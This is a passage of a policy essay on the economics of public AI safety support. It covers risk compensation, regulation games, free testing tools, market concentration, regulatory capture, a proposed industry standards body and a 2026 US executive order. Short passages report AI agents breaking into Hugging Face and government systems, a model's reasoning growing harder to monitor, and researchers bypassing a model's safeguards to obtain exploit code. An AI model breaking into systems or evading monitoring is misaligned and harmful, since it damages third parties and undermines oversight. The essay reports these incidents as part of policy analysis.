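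A developer without rivals can respond in the same way. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how people use safer things more dangerously, models one developer choosing how capable a system to deploy. If C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at zero and a good outcome at C + k, where k is the value of a world without the system. Its best choice is C = S − k, or to deploy nothing if S is below k. The table sets k at 1.

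| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if C can't usefully exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

More safety work leads this developer to take more risks and makes the world less safe, until extra capability stops being useful. According to the essay, aircraft followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so fewer planes would crash than do now. Once people flew about as much as they wanted to, further safety work made crashes rarer.

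Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result in a model of a different kind of race. Two firms choose how fast to advance, safety research advances at its own steady speed, and the danger starts when the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. Suppose racing side by side would raise each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep to that pace, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year, and they are better off than if they raced when racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. If safety research moves at 80 per cent of top speed, a risk of 2 per cent is enough, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace.

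The models differ mainly in what a competitor can lose. Stafford and colleagues' race ends when somebody wins, so a state that waits may lose for good. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning as long as there is no disaster, and either can speed up again if its rival does. Even when safety research is fast, both firms may still race because each expects the other to, unless the danger is high enough. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built.

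The evidence from outside AI is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence for it is strongest in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race. Competing AI developers are therefore more like NASCAR drivers than ordinary drivers, but they may not get the quick feedback about danger that racing drivers do.

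*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people also responded to what their opponent had just done. This supports the idea that competition affects risk-taking, but it doesn't show that better safety methods make people more reckless. The essay suggests, only as a possibility, that training on human feedback made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

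The best reply to this worry is that AI developers may be holding back very little. A reader of the essay made this point. The author largely agreed but expected developers to hold back more as systems become more powerful. They may already be starting to do so. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development and the leaders of other American AI firms supported the idea. If companies do hold back because of the danger, a new safety method could remove their reason to.

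Of the things governments supply, training methods are probably the most likely to make AI riskier, because a method that works on models of any size makes the next, more dangerous model easier to release. Tests are less likely to do so, because they don't make a system any safer and may show a developer that it has underestimated the danger. Both *Notes on risk compensation* and Stafford and colleagues suggest that funders can reduce this risk by favouring methods that make today's models safer but do less for the most powerful ones. Stafford and colleagues add that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small improvement until they have a large one. Waiting can also be dangerous, because if bitter rivals are already using their riskiest technology, even a small improvement helps.

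### When one company's duty is another's excuse

Most AI products pass through several companies. In Fast Company Middle East, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer uses the example of an application for writing clinical notes, which one company builds on another's general-purpose model. A rule that applies only to the application builder might lead the model's developer to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, set this out as a game with five steps:

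1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose producer, the specialist that adapts its technology, or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The producer raises the technology's safety from zero to a level it chooses.
4. The specialist may raise it further, and must meet any minimum that applies to it.
5. The product earns revenue that rises with its final safety, and the companies divide it. If either has dropped out, neither earns anything.

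In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The table shows the results for different minimums, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum level | Producer reaches | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
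|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only, 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist only, 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Producer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.40, the producer knows the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever happens. The producer can do nothing, collect half of 0.40 and pay no costs, which earns it more profit than it would make without the rule. The specialist does more work, but the product is less safe. Under these assumptions, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing because the producer would lose too much revenue by doing no work. A minimum above 0.5 improves the product, but the producer leaves the specialist with no profit.

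When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, the product becomes safer and both earn more. An agreement without a regulator wouldn't work, because the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. The producer knows this and wouldn't rely on the promise. A legal minimum prevents the specialist from stopping early.

The equal split is a simplification, since in the full game the companies bargain over the split after hearing the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety however the revenue is divided, provided that each company gets a share. In their worked example with bargaining, a minimum of 0.49 lowers final safety slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. In another example, with three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

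The compulsory minimum causes this danger, so free tools carry much less of it. Suppose a government gives the specialist a testing tool that halves its costs. With the same equal split and no minimum, the specialist adds 0.5 instead of 0.25, the producer still adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.75. The producer doesn't cut back because each extra unit of safety earns the same revenue. If each extra unit were worth less than the last, as in the earlier example of ten developers sharing a tool, the producer would probably do less.

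A free tool can still lose its effect if a fixed minimum is also in force. Suppose the specialist must already reach a safety level of 0.65, and the product would stop at 0.5 without that rule. Once the tool arrives, the product would reach 0.75 with no rule at all. With the rule in place, however, the producer does better by adding nothing and leaving the specialist to reach 0.65 alone. The tool then saves the companies money without making the product safer. Governments that supply tools to companies that adapt AI models, as Singapore does, therefore have a reason to keep any minimum standards up to date and to apply them to the model's developer too.

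### Why another model finds no such loss

In Tsoy's October 2026 model of one supplier and several competing customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots, a safety rule never reduces the total amount invested in safety. Suppose the supplier's work is worth 40 units to each agency, and each agency adds 60 of its own to reach 100. If the government requires the agencies' chatbots to reach 80, nothing changes because they are already above it. If it requires 120, the agencies add 20 more. If it instead requires the supplier to provide 70, the agencies cut their own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100.

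Tsoy's model differs from Laufer and colleagues' mainly in when the companies agree on money. Laufer and colleagues' producer knows its share of the revenue before it decides how much safety to build in, and it collects that share even if the specialist does all the work. Tsoy's supplier invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it skimps on safety, each agency has to spend more to make its chatbot safe, so the agency gains less from the supplier's AI model and will pay a lower fee. The supplier therefore bears part of the cost of skimping.

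Tsoy also attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple formula for costs and not modeling competition between the adapting companies. Tsoy in turn assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, that the agencies are alike, and that the AI model isn't so useful that one agency could drive out the others. The result covers only ordinary accidents, not catastrophes. Strict rules also reduce profits, so the agencies may refuse to use the model or the supplier may leave the market.

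Both papers present theoretical models without testing their predictions against what companies actually spend on safety. To decide which model fits a particular market, a government could find out whether developers there earn more from customers when their AI models are safer. A hospital that tests several AI models before negotiating a contract is closer to the agencies in Tsoy's model. A small firm that pays a listed price has no such bargaining power, and its supplier may lose little by leaving safety to the firm. Government help that lets customers compare the safety of AI models before they buy works in both cases, because it makes it harder for suppliers to charge for safety they didn't provide.

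### Mistaking a pass for proof

Public tools may also make people believe that a model is safer than it is. If the developer from *Notes on risk compensation*, with S at 4 and k at 1, thinks that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3 and expects a 42 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The real chance is 17 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if it had known the truth. When S is 1, a well-informed developer would deploy nothing, but one that makes the same mistake deploys a system and has a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

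A test can create this kind of mistake if people forget how often it misses a problem. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test never raises a false alarm. If it catches 15 of the 20, then 85 models pass and 5 of them, about 6 per cent, are dangerous. If the testers use too small a computing budget and catch only 4, then 96 models pass and 16 of them, about 17 per cent, are dangerous. That is hardly better than the 20 per cent before testing, yet the testers can still truthfully announce that a model passed.

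Some public tests and tools have misled people in ways like this, or could easily have done so. Examples are the suspiciously good Farsi scores in the international network's joint exercise, the Inspect Evals tests that failed silently, and the shipping model trained by Baines and colleagues, which would have passed a test that only asked about its values. In each case the testers or users found the problem, and no developer is known to have released a dangerous model because of it.

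AISI's July 2026 incident was more serious, although the false reassurance came from an outdated assessment of the risk of internet access, not a public test. If a specialist institute can rely on an old assessment for too long, a company facing a release deadline could do the same with an old test.

These cases are decent evidence that a reassuring result can be wrong, but much weaker evidence that public tests make developers more reckless overall, because a developer without a test would still have to guess how dangerous its model was. Many people who work on AI safety already think the big companies underestimate the risks, and a good test can correct that. The reader who commented on *Notes on risk compensation* also argues that shared tests help companies agree on how great the danger is. Otherwise, the company that worries least may press ahead while the others hold back.

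Tests are least misleading when they come with a measure of what they miss. A public body can train a model to have the dangerous ability or habit, run the test on it, and publish how often the test finds the problem. It can also give each result an expiry date, so nobody relies on it for a much stronger model or a different scaffold. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends safety work that people underrate, because they will take fewer risks in response. Another reader suggests publicising the gap when people overrate a safety measure, and compares such measures to greenwashing. For a government, that could mean publicising the faults in its tests as prominently as the tests themselves.

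## What happens when a few developers are much larger than the rest?

A handful of AI companies are far bigger than their rivals and far richer than the public bodies that try to help them. Their size affects which kinds of public help are useful, and it gives them influence over what those bodies do.

### How big is the gap?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 that it expected to spend at least $91 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets, or more than $10 million an hour. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, had $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Much of Alphabet's spending serves its search engine and cloud customers, so the comparison exaggerates its spending on AI models. But even a tenth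 of Alphabet's spending would match the centre's annual budget about every ten hours.

The centre is also a small part of its own agency. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which CAISI got $10 million (figures from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for NIST to be fully funded). A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would double the centre's budget to $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million and proposed that amount in committee, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The British institute, AISI, has a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's.

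Developers also differ greatly in size. In August 2025 the Canadian company Cohere raised $500 million. A few weeks later Anthropic raised $13 billion, 26 times as much. Computing power is similarly uneven. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said its main cluster had 200,000 chips, about 37 times as many as all the researchers using Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer share.

Staff are harder to compare because money isn't the only thing that attracts them. AISI has over 100 technical staff, and CAISI had less than a third of AISI's total headcount in mid-2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts who can test models could easily earn more at private companies, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty" in government. A large developer can also fund public work directly. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to AISI's Alignment Project was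 about three-quarters of CAISI's annual budget.

### One large developer and nine small ones

Suppose one developer in the earlier example is much larger than the others. The testing tool still has quality Q, and each unit of quality still costs 1. The large developer gains 5.5 × ln(Q), perhaps because it has far more customers, and each of the nine small ones gains 0.5 × ln(Q). Together they gain 10 × ln(Q), as before, so the best quality for the group is still 10.

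A small improvement is worth 5.5/Q to the large developer, so it keeps building until Q reaches 5.5. A small developer would not build beyond 0.5, so it contributes nothing and uses what the large one has built. Without government help, this group does much better than the ten equal developers, who stopped at 1.

Now the state supplies 3 units for free. The large developer still wants 5.5, so it cuts its own effort to 2.5, and the total stays at 5.5. The same 3 units raised quality from 1 to 3 among equal developers, but here they only save the large developer money. Quality wouldn't rise until the state supplied more than 5.5 units, and supplying 7 would raise it by only 1.5.

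This assumes that the large developer lets everyone use its tools. If each developer keeps its tools private, the large one still builds 5.5 for itself, but each small one has only 0.5. A free public tool of quality 3 then raises the small developers to 3, while the large one cuts its own building to 2.5 and stays at 5.5. In the table, the net gain is the total gain to all ten developers minus what they and the state spend.

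| Developers' own tools | State supplies | Large developer's quality | Each small developer's quality | Total spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.55 |
| Shared | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.55 |
| Private | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | −3.74 |
| Private | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 8.82 |
| Private | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12.46 |

When tools are private, 3 units of public supply raise the net gain by more than 12, partly because nine companies no longer each pay for the same poor tool. General-purpose public tools help the small developers but leave the large developer's tool no better than before. Public supply improves tools at the frontier only if the state goes beyond what the large developer would have built or supplies something it can't make. The nuclear indicators that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic are a good example, because Anthropic had no spending of its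 own on such a list that it could cut in response.

A government could instead pay part of the large developer's bill. If the state covered 45 per cent of the cost, each unit would cost the developer 0.55, and it would build until 5.5/Q fell to 0.55, at Q = 10. The state would pay 4.5, less than half what it would pay to supply a tool of quality 10 by itself. But it would be giving public money to one of the richest companies in the world, on condition that the company shared the result. Officials would also have to distinguish new safety work from ordinary engineering relabelled as safety work.

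Crowding out is probably weaker in practice than in the example, which treats a public unit as a perfect replacement for a private one. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, James Andreoni found that when a tax paid for part of a shared good, people cut their voluntary contributions by only about 70 per cent of the tax. At that rate the large developer would cut 2.1 units instead of 3, and quality would rise by 0.9. But Andreoni's subjects were people playing for small sums, and nobody appears to have measured the effect among AI companies.

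### Who already has better tools?

The evidence on who uses public tools mostly fits the example. The documented users of Inspect are mainly nonprofits and government institutes, while the largest developers do much of their testing with their own software. OpenAI, for instance, has an internal test of how its models behave when they operate a computer. The share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz assumes that the major companies test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, but he questions whether a bad result would stop anything.

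Some frontier developers do use public tools. xAI ran its hacking puzzles in Inspect, and Anthropic built Petri on it. But a large developer that adopts a public tool may only be saving itself the work of writing one, like the developer that cuts its own effort from 5.5 to 2.5. So adoption by a frontier developer is weaker evidence of safer models than adoption by a small company that previously had no such tool.

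The largest developers still need some help. The figure of 5.5 is the quality that is profitable for the developer, and it leaves out most of the harm that would fall on other people. OpenAI had more testing tools than almost anyone in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that its models also compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments. In the company's own tests, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Problems like this appear first at the frontier, where general-purpose public tools help least.

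### Four months behind

Some of the worst harm may still come from smaller developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Mozilla has long favoured open software and might be expected to overstate its quality, but AISI, which has no such attachment, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months.

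If a frontier model can do something dangerous, an open-weight model may be able to do it about six months later, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. This makes the move from 0.5 to 3 more valuable than it looks in the example, where a small developer's tools matter only in proportion to its own gains.

Free tools can't do all of this work, though. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which can download Inspect like everyone else but are unlikely to get classified help from an American or British agency. Better testing also does little good if the developer publishes the weights whatever the tests find. And safeguards that work at release may fail once somebody retrains the model.

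Public testers have the advantage of not needing permission to test open-weight models. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 without an agreement with DeepSeek, and the White House could not delay AISI's tests of open-weight models as it had delayed AISI's tests of closed ones. Governments can also learn from early tests of closed models roughly what everyone will be able to download a few months later. That warning helps hospitals and banks, which can use the time to repair their systems, much more than it helps the closed model's developer. This gives a public body good reason to pay for tests that the developer could easily have run itself.

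### Who advises the advisers?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep out competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 policy experts about American AI rules. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues officials pay attention to, 13 described direct advocacy and 10 described influence over academics. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules or none. The interviews record what informed people suspect, and the study didn't try to measure how much companies had changed any rule.

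A body that only offers help can be captured too. It might write tests of things companies already do well, or soften a report to keep its access to unreleased models. There is no public evidence that AISI has done either, and in its account of the July incident it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that misbehaved most. But a few weeks later AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had decided not to give it. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test each new model has to consider what the developer thinks of it.

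The companies' defenders reply that nobody else knows enough. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues more carefully that the risks are hard for anyone but the most technically sophisticated to see, so governments should encourage the people who know most to set standards, under official supervision and with penalties for bad behaviour. Microsoft donates to Brookings, which says donations don't influence its authors' findings.

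This reply seems right about training models and wrong about attacking finished ones. Few outsiders have watched a frontier training run, and officials would probably write bad rules for one without the companies' engineers. But AISI's staff found weaknesses in every system they tested, which suggests that a public body can match the companies' knowledge where it can hire the right people and get access.

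The companies' motives are also mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their views about safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the largest developers are commercially vulnerable, because cheaper models are catching up just as these developers seek investment from the public. Strict rules for all developers would help the largest ones whether or not they believed in the rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

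The large companies also disagree with each other. In September 2026 Jensen Huang called the warnings about AI irresponsible. He was then the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most AI systems, and an informal adviser to President Trump. A government captured by Nvidia would adopt very different policies from one captured by Anthropic.

### A standards body without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted most of the money for talented staff and large-scale computing to come from industry, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms police themselves.

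On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted the federal government to be involved, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, blames public opposition from Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Li also reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

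The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not settled whether it would run tests itself. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. Nobody had decided how the two would divide the work.

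FINRA is a flattering comparison for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively named it. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. The proposed authority would have no agency above it, and Stan found no account of how it would enforce anything. The nuclear industry's successful system of self-policing also had a federal regulator behind it. Senator Bernie Sanders objected more bluntly at an event in Washington, calling for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

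Membership may matter as much as enforcement. The first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models qualify, so three companies would largely decide which of their competitors count as frontier developers. Li reports a fear that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might find it hard to help write the standards. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere is one of their smaller rivals, but smaller companies can reasonably object to a rule-writing body they can't join.

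The list of possible leaders shows how few people have the necessary expertise. According to Li, the working group discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as candidates for science adviser. Barnes founded METR, which tests these companies' models, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Some people on the wider list had not been approached. Such overlaps are inevitable in a small field, but they make it harder to find a judge with no connection to any of the parties.

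Competition law is less of an obstacle than the companies sometimes suggest. Several current and former officials said in 2026 that existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq cites a 2014 precedent, when American competition authorities announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was very unlikely to break the law. Test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour look similar. Agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it don't, and the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover them. So the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh model, in which rivals keep to the pace of safety research, has the least legal certainty.

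The Joint Commitment that companies made with the White House, also known as the White House accord, has earlier deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to have their promised internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the president called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but by early December there was no solid confirmation that it had started. The six companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before anyone can certify them.

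### Rules for the largest only

The simplest response to a concentrated market is to impose duties only on the largest companies. Compliance has fixed costs, so a safety team costing $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% at a company with revenue of $50 million. Requiring both to employ such a team protects the large company from competition by the small one.

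Australia chose this approach in November 2026. Its government plans to require frontier AI companies to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The announcement gave no starting date or threshold for which companies the duties would cover, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

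It is hard to decide where to set the threshold because open-weight models follow the leading closed models so closely. Australia describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Suppose the leading closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in May. By then the leading developer has a better model, so the open-weight model is no longer at the cutting edge and might be exempt from the duties, although it is as capable as the model that had to meet them in January and much harder to withdraw. A fixed level of capability would cover both models, but it would also cover more small companies every year. One solution might be to fix the level and scale the duties to the company's size, with the state providing free testing to companies that can't afford their own.

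Some duties would affect only the leaders in practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the followers are a little over four months behind and don't wait, the delay could use up half to three-quarters of the lead. That is an upper limit, because the leaders would continue other work during the wait. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows and this worry is manageable.

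### Making the largest pay

A levy would make the companies that create the need for public testing pay for it. If Congress gave the American centre the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs and divided the bill equally among the six companies in the accord, each would pay about $17 million a year. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 exceeded that amount every two hours, on average.

In the example with private tools, the state could charge the large developer for the 3 units it supplies. The developer would pay a levy of 3, build 3 fewer units itself and be no worse off, since its tool would still have a quality of 5.5. The nine small developers would move from 0.5 to 3. The large developer might object that the public tool was useless to it. If so, it would lose the full 3, but the small developers would still gain about 12.6 between them, four times as much. A levy of 3 wouldn't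 improve the large developer's own tool, though. To do that, the state would have to raise and spend more than 5.5.

Whoever pays the testers may come to expect something in return. A company can withdraw a donation, such as OpenAI's to the Alignment Project, and the public body receiving it knows that. A compulsory levy that the government sets and collects removes most of that threat. Britain already funds some regulators this way, and the firms that the Financial Conduct Authority supervises pay for all its work. Hassabis's proposal for mostly industry funding could rely on donations or a levy, and the companies' influence over the testers would depend heavily on which.

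### Evaluators who stay

A public body can also send people instead of tools. In autumn 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that these evaluators have started work, and he wants a law to require them. OpenAI made a similar commitment, and the White House accord encourages the idea.

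Resident evaluators suit a market with very few large companies. Placing two at each of the six signatories would take twelve people and, at an assumed $400,000 each, $4.8 million a year. That is little compared with the companies' budgets but nearly half of what CAISI had. Resident evaluators can also see whether anyone changed a training run or delayed a release after a bad result, which a public tool never shows.

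The early experience has been mixed. Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but writes that they have not given them the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also writes that Anthropic has one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. If that is right, an evaluator who can read only the documents prepared for outsiders will learn little more than the public does.

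People who spend years inside a company may also come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. The American nuclear regulator has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how long each one can stay at a site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, ideally on a public salary. But each newcomer would need months to learn how a company trains its models, and the company may have replaced its best model by then.

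## When does voluntary support need obligations behind it?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can watch it ignore a bad test result but can't make it act on one. Public bodies that supply tests, money and advice are usually in the same position. They can rely on goodwill as long as their help is worth more to a developer than what they want in return. That bargain is fragile with the largest developers, which need the help least and lose the most from a delayed release.

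### What a government has to decide

A government that offers help must decide whether using it is optional, rewarded or required. It must also decide what to ask of developers in return, who will check that they comply, and what happens to those that refuse. Existing schemes combine these choices in very different ways.

| Scheme | Use | What the state gets | Who checks | What a developer loses by refusing |
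|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Inspect | Optional | Nothing | Nobody | A free tool |
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Optional | Early access to models | CAISSI's testers | Officially, only the testing |
| Texas's law on NIST's generative AI profile | Rewarded with a legal defence | Nothing, unless the state sues | A court | The defence |
| EU Code of Practice | Rewarded with an easier way to show compliance | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | EU AI Office | The easier route, but not the legal duties |

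In an invented example, a government offers free classified testing to any developer that hands over its model 30 days before release. The testing saves a small developer $2 million and the delay costs it $500,000, so it accepts. A frontier developer already has good tests, so the offer is worth only $1 million to it, while the delay costs it $200 million in sales. It will refuse unless refusing costs it more than $199 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a single violation, wouldn't make it accept, but a ban on selling the model would.

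Real companies also care about their reputations and about the danger itself, which is partly why five of them agreed to let CAISI test their models. But as far as the public knows, those agreements didn't impose a fixed wait, and in 2026 the American government asked for one.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of new AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the agencies to build a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners,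 and would help choose those partners. One clause rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence.

On paper this was an enabling approach, in which the state would contribute a test built on secret knowledge and companies would contribute early access. An article in Just Security called the benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but argued that the government had undermined it by refusing to make the review binding. Another article there pointed out that the president couldn't have made it binding alone. Compulsory licensing would have needed authority from an existing or new statute.

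Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies met their August deadline with a framework that covers only hacking ability. On 4 August, officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework, which they decided not to publish. Nolan (2026) describes some of it in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies submit a nearly finished model to officials from several agencies. The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and even the developer's staff may have limited access to it. These restrictions could be a useful safeguard, because companies often use a model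 internally well before they release it.

Secrecy makes such a framework hard to plan around. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but points out that American export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company selling encryption software can look up the key length that brings its products under the rules, even though it doesn't know how officials assess them. For AI, the government could publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, which matters to AISI.

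### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government began to use compulsion ten days after the order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

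The two sides disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. But a White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls as a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

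The order got results. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, CAISI had tested it, and the department had lifted the controls. Anthropic also promised earlier access to major new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. It offered computing power for the government's own testing and research.

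It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the classifier also stops attackers from doing something they could easily do elsewhere. Anthropic had let government testers examine its models for nearly two years, but that cooperation didn't protect it from the order.

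The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department sent one company a confidential letter saying it now needed a licence for certain exports. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Serving a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" controlled technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's code or parameters, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

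The department could reply that foreign companies can copy many of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, as Anthropic has complained. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though an expert can reconstruct the original code from it with a lot of work. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the Center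 for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

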